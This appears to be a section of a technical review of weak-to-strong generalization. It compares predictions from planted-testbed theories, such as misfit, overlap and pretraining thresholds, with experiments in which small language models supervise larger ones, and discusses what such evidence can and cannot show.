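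In 2024, Charikar and colleagues followed their planted regression runs with experiments on three datasets of molecular properties. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer language model pretrained for 100 epochs on molecules written as text. The supervisors were eight much smaller two-layer models, pretrained for two epochs. Their width (the number of features they compute) ranged from 8 to 96. As in the planted runs, the representations stayed frozen and training fitted only a final linear function.

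According to the misfit theorem, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, apart from some error terms. Charikar and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the supervisor for which this difference is smallest. The table shows their results, averaged over three data splits, for Lipop, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fats.

| Supervisor's width | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Student's true error | Excess over the prediction |
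|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

The rule picks the best of the eight students and orders 25 of the 28 pairs correctly. In each of the three pairs it gets wrong, the two students' true errors differ by less than 0.014, which is small compared with the standard deviation between splits of up to 0.049.

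The magnitudes are less accurate. The true error is higher than the prediction in every row, so the misfit overstates the gain for all eight supervisors. The excess is largest for the widest supervisors, so the rule also overstates how much the choice of supervisor matters. It predicts a difference of 0.30 between the best and worst students, but the actual difference is 0.17.

The rule did worse on the other two datasets. On ESOL, which is about solubility in water, it picked the best student again, but the predicted error was negative for four of the eight supervisors. Since a squared error can't be negative, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the error terms aren't negligible. On FreeSolv, which is about the energy released when a molecule dissolves, the rule picked a student with an error of 5.00, while the best student's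 error was 3.84.

The next table uses the published results to compare the theory-based rule with simply choosing the widest supervisor.

| Dataset | Pairs ordered correctly by error minus misfit | Pairs ordered correctly by width | Error of the student chosen by error minus misfit | Error of the student chosen by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 25 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | 21 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
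| FreeSolv | 19 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 5.00 | 4.78 |

Overall, width orders 73 of the 84 pairs correctly, and the theory's rule orders 65 correctly. The theory's ranking carries over to some extent, but on these datasets it is no more useful than knowing which supervisor is widest.

The rule also requires the supervisor's true error, which is a practical problem because anyone with the labelled examples to measure it could use them to score the eight students directly. The rule would help mainly when that error is known from another source, such as a published evaluation whose labels are unavailable.

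Charikar and colleagues report that gain and misfit are related in much the same way on ordinary text. In one experiment, the language model BERT learned from smaller versions of itself to grade essays by pupils learning English. In another, a large French model learned from eight smaller ones to rate reviews of public services. The representations were frozen in these experiments too.

### Misfit and gain in text classifiers

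Mulgund and Pabbaraju used the smallest GPT-2 language model to supervise three larger ones. All four models date from 2019 and are very small by current standards. Three of the four datasets consist of questions about short passages, science and everyday situations, and the fourth consists of Amazon product reviews.

All the students had a lower test loss than their supervisor on all four datasets. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss, and on three datasets their accuracy never fell as their size increased. The sign and ordering of the gain therefore matched the planted runs, but its magnitude did not, because the gain was smaller than the misfit.

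Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute the difference between misfit and gain to a failure of realizability, and point out that the strong models had a substantial test loss even when trained on true labels. This supports their explanation but isn't conclusive, because ambiguous questions or too few training examples would also leave a loss. Another possible cause is that the student averages only a limited number of logistic regressions. When the researchers raised this number from 1 to 100, the difference shrank on every dataset except ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes. But the improvement levelled off, so a larger number probably wouldn't have eliminated the difference.

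Because the three students had the same supervisor, the theory ranks them by misfit alone. If this ranking were reliable, it would be very useful, because it requires no true labels. However, ranking the students by size gives the same order, so the experiment doesn't show that misfit adds any information. And in the planted regression runs with the roles swapped, a larger misfit meant a larger loss, so the student with the largest misfit would be the worst choice.

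### Predicting the gain from the two representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compare the features of the two models. They use the main directions of variation in each model's features to construct a space of functions that the strong model can learn but the weak model can't. The part of the true labels that lies in this space determines how far the student falls short of its potential under weak supervision. They also derive a practical measure that can be computed from the representations alone, without labels. It predicted trends in student performance on molecular data and on five language tasks with 52 language models.

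This is compatible with Li and Cai's result that unlabelled data can leave even the sign of the gain undetermined, because their result is about what must be true for every possible labelling of the data. A label-free measure can still predict trends if the labels of natural tasks tend to depend on the missing functions to a similar degree. That is a pattern observed in the tasks tested so far, and a task that depends unusually heavily on something the supervisor can't represent could be an exception.

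### Overlap that has to be estimated

Shin and colleagues planted the overlap between easy and hard patterns in their Gaussian testbed, but in natural text they had to estimate it. In their 2024 experiments, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 19 text datasets, and they fitted only linear functions of the student's features. They also used nine datasets in which the supervisor combined several simple labelling rules and the student was a four-layer network. In both setups, they sorted examples into overlapping and non-overlapping ones with their detection algorithm, then varied the share of overlapping examples in the student's training data from 0 to 100%.

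The student's improvement generally rose with this share. Shin and colleagues describe the same three regimes as in the testbed. They don't claim that every dataset goes through all three, and they note that a dataset with few overlapping examples can reach a high share only by removing most of the others. Any threshold therefore depends on the size of the dataset as well as the amount of overlap.

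A simpler explanation for the trend is that the labels become more accurate. The non-overlapping examples include those on which the supervisor has low confidence, which are likely to have the least accurate labels. Replacing them with overlapping examples therefore improves the labels, which should help the student whether or not overlap matters. In a planted testbed, an experimenter can separate the two effects by swapping overlapping examples for easy-only ones with equally accurate labels. On natural data, the same test would require true labels, to ensure equal accuracy, and a detector that reliably distinguishes overlapping from easy-only examples.

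A second experiment tested whether the algorithm could choose between sources of data. Shin and colleagues split the student's training data into two sources, one with 90% estimated overlap and one with 10%, and the algorithm chose which to draw from over 25 rounds. On Amazon reviews and on DREAM, a dataset of questions about dialogues, the resulting student did better on average over 20 runs than one trained on randomly chosen sources. But Shin and colleagues used the same detector to create the two sources and to measure their overlap, so the better source was much easier to find than it would be if someone else had collected the data. They also warn that the method won't always help, particularly when overlap is rare or the detector is noisy.

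### A threshold during pretraining

In the planted model from Yao and colleagues' 2026 paper on pretraining, weak labels can improve a student only if it starts close enough to the true direction. To test whether this threshold carries over to pretrained models, they ran weak-to-strong training on hundreds of checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout pretraining. They report that early checkpoints fail to beat their supervisors and later ones succeed, and they call the change a phase transition. The gain was also larger in models that more clearly encoded concepts as directions in their internal activations.

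At most, this shows that a threshold exists in language models too. The planted threshold is an angle, and nobody can measure the angle between a language model and the true concept. The theory also couldn't have predicted where the threshold falls, because the region it guarantees is many times smaller than the one in Yao and colleagues' own simulations.

A threshold is also weak evidence for the mechanism in the model. A student that has barely begun pretraining will usually have worse features than its supervisor, so almost every theory of weak-to-strong generalization predicts a loss at first and a gain later. The word "transition" can be misleading, because the sign of the gain changes abruptly even if the gain itself rises smoothly through zero. A better test would compare checkpoints that are equally accurate when trained on true labels but differ in how they represent the concept.

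### Frozen features and fine-tuning

Charikar and colleagues, like Mulgund and Pabbaraju, use frozen features in their theory and experiments. Developers usually change a language model's internal weights when they fine-tune it, which changes the functions the student can reach. The student may then be able to represent the truth better, but it may also be able to represent more of its supervisor's errors.

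EleutherAI's experiments are the most useful comparison because they used the same pair of models as Shin and colleagues. EleutherAI fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to the model's weights. The PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models' scores allowed a comparison. EleutherAI also trained probes on frozen features from the middle of the network, including a logistic regression similar to the students in the planted classification runs. The probes did worse than the fine-tuned student on many datasets, sometimes with extremely low PGRs, though they occasionally did better. Changing the layer or the penalty strength did not clearly improve the results.

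This suggests that even the sign of the gain can depend on whether the features are frozen. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the fine-tuned student also used early stopping and an extra loss term that rewards confidence, both of which may discourage imitation. Shin and colleagues justify using frozen features by citing Burns and colleagues, who found that probes and full fine-tuning often gave similar results. The evidence is therefore mixed, and the effect of freezing probably depends on the task and the models.

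### Errors that the two models share

In many planted testbeds, the supervisor's errors are independent of the student's because the experimenter generates them separately. For example, in one run, Charikar and colleagues added separate random noise to the supervisor's and the student's representations. Real language models learn from similar text, often with similar architectures, so a supervisor and student may well share misconceptions.

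Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two language models' mistakes are, after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. They find that gains from weak-to-strong training tend to be larger when the supervisor and student are less similar, which they attribute to complementary knowledge. They also find that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike. Because they compare existing models, which differ in many other ways, their results don't isolate the effect of shared mistakes the way an experiment with planted errors could.

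The regression formula shows why the effect could be large. Suppose the supervisor's error is 1 and the part of the truth that the student can't express is 0.1. If the student can express 20% of the supervisor's error, it removes the other 0.8 but adds 0.1 of its own, so its error is 0.7 lower than the supervisor's. If it can instead express 95%, it removes only 0.05, and its error is 0.05 higher than the supervisor's.

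### Finite data and repeated training

Theories often assume unlimited weak labels, and in most of them a student that trains for too long ends up copying its supervisor. With a finite dataset, the student can do worse than its supervisor.

Yao and colleagues (2025) test their version of the misfit inequality only on synthetic data. Their experiments with language models concern a more general bound on the difference between the supervisor's and the student's errors. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to pick the preferred response from pairs in CAI-Harmless, a dataset about avoiding harmful answers. They used 4,000 examples to train the supervisors, 4,000 to train the students on weak labels and 4,000 for testing.

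After a single pass through the data, a given student did better with a better supervisor, as almost any theory would predict. With more passes, the students' accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors, and the largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than the smallest, which had supervised it and scored 90.95%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the weak labels.

A student that copied the supervisor exactly would match its accuracy of 90.95%. The student scored lower, so it must have made more new mistakes than it corrected, which can happen when a large network repeatedly fits 4,000 examples. A theory that assumes unlimited data can predict when copying begins, but it leaves out this additional source of error. Training length also mattered for the planted mistakes in ErrOPD.

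### Labels that people dispute

A planted concept gives every input one right answer, whereas annotators of natural data may make careless mistakes or disagree about the right answer.

Careless mistakes mainly affect the magnitude. If a random 20% of yes-or-no test labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of a will have a measured accuracy of

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

A true gain of 10 percentage points then appears as 6 points. The sign of the gain doesn't change, and neither does the PGR on average, because the mistakes shrink its numerator and denominator by the same factor. But the PGR becomes much harder to estimate, because the same sampling error is now larger relative to the difference being measured.

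Real disagreement is more serious because it may be systematic, and a systematic bias can reverse the sign of the measured gain. For example, if most annotators prefer longer answers, a student that learns to judge quality regardless of length may appear to do worse than a supervisor that imitates their preference.

The choice of datasets can hide this problem. Mulgund and Pabbaraju used four of the five datasets in OpenAI's public weak-to-strong code. They left out the fifth, which contains human preferences between pairs of responses, because earlier results on it were so noisy that no model seemed to do better than guessing. This was reasonable for a test of their inequality, but their natural experiments leave out the dataset most similar to the human feedback that developers use to train assistants. Some preference datasets are much easier. Even the smallest GPT-2 model was more than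 90% accurate on CAI-Harmless.

### Neighbours that nobody has defined

Expansion and robustness depend on which inputs count as neighbours. A planted testbed can include a list of neighbours, but ordinary text doesn't come with one. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound depends heavily on the choice of neighbours.

If neighbours are defined narrowly, for example as two reviews that differ only in punctuation, robustness is easy to satisfy. But wrongly labelled reviews may have few correctly labelled neighbours, in which case expansion fails. With a broad definition, such as any two reviews of the same film, expansion is easy to satisfy, but a good student shouldn't be robust because reviews of the same film often deserve different labels. The theory applies only if some definition between these extremes satisfies both conditions.

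How neighbours are defined matters even when the definition seems sensible. In the earlier example with ten points, removing one of the six links removed the guarantee of a gain. Lang and colleagues used a paraphrasing model to define neighbours for film reviews, and a different model could have given a different estimate of expansion. Long computer programs and mathematical arguments have no obvious equivalent of a paraphrase, and changing one symbol in them can change the right answer.

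### What a counterexample can refute

Some conclusions don't depend on whether the constructions resemble language models. One valid construction that has a gain without a given condition refutes the claim that the condition is always necessary for a gain. One that has the condition but no gain refutes the claim that the condition is always sufficient.

| Claim | Construction that refutes it |
|---|---|
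| The student must be larger than its supervisor | Zeinalpour and Najafi's student gains with exactly the same features as its supervisor |
| The student must be pretrained | Oh and colleagues' student gains from small random starting weights |
| The student will gain if true labels would make it better than its supervisor | In Li and Cai's first world, the student's error would be 1 with true labels and the supervisor's is 3.25, but weak labels give the student an error of 4.25 |
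| A large misfit implies a gain | In Charikar and colleagues' runs with swapped roles, the student does worse by about the size of the misfit |

Oh and colleagues' student model doesn't refute Yao and colleagues' 2026 claim about pretraining, because that claim covers only language models. For the same reason, evidence supporting the claim has to come from language models.

A testbed with planted ground truth cannot show that a condition holds in a particular language model. Even if overlap produces a gain in the testbed, a language model's gain from weak labels may have another cause, such as expansion, early stopping or a better representation. EleutherAI's 21 positive results are good evidence that gains are common, but they do little to distinguish between theories that all predict gains.

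Theorems are more useful for detecting false assumptions. If a theorem's conclusion is false for a real model, at least one of its assumptions must also be false. For example, the negative predicted errors on ESOL show that either at least one of the theorem's assumptions failed or the test data didn't represent the distribution accurately. They don't show whether realizability or exact minimization failed.

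### Isolating a cause or planting the answer

The main argument for planted testbeds is that they let researchers change one thing at a time. Moving from a smaller GPT-2 student to a larger one changes the number of parameters, the quality of the features and the ability to copy mistakes all at once. Charikar and colleagues' planted run with little pretraining data changed only the data, so it could separate the effect of model size from the effect of representation quality. Ordinary comparisons between language models rarely separate the two, because developers usually improve both together.

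Testbeds can also suggest experiments on real models. If gains depend on the student being unable to express its supervisor's errors, making those errors easy to express should eliminate the gain. Burns and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind by putting the weak label in the prompt. Such a test is better evidence for a mechanism than another positive gain, because it changes the suspected cause in the language model itself.

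Critics can reply that designers tend to plant the mechanism they hope to find, as in Shin and colleagues' Gaussian testbed and Charikar and colleagues' realizable run. A paper's experiments on natural data aren't always an independent check either, because they can share the assumptions of the synthetic ones. Charikar and colleagues froze the features of their language models too, and Shin and colleagues' detector is built on the assumption that patterns divide into easy and hard, which the experiment is meant to support.

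This objection is strongest when the design determines the result, as it often does for the sign of the gain. It is weaker for results the designers could not easily have foreseen, such as the location of a threshold or the reversal in the run with little pretraining data. For the natural experiments, the more pressing problem is the lack of comparisons with simpler predictors. A supervisor's width predicted the best molecular students at least as well as the misfit theorem did, and ranking the GPT-2 students by size gave the same order as ranking them by misfit. A result on natural data is good evidence for a planted mechanism only if simpler facts about the models, such as size and accuracy, wouldn't also have predicted it.
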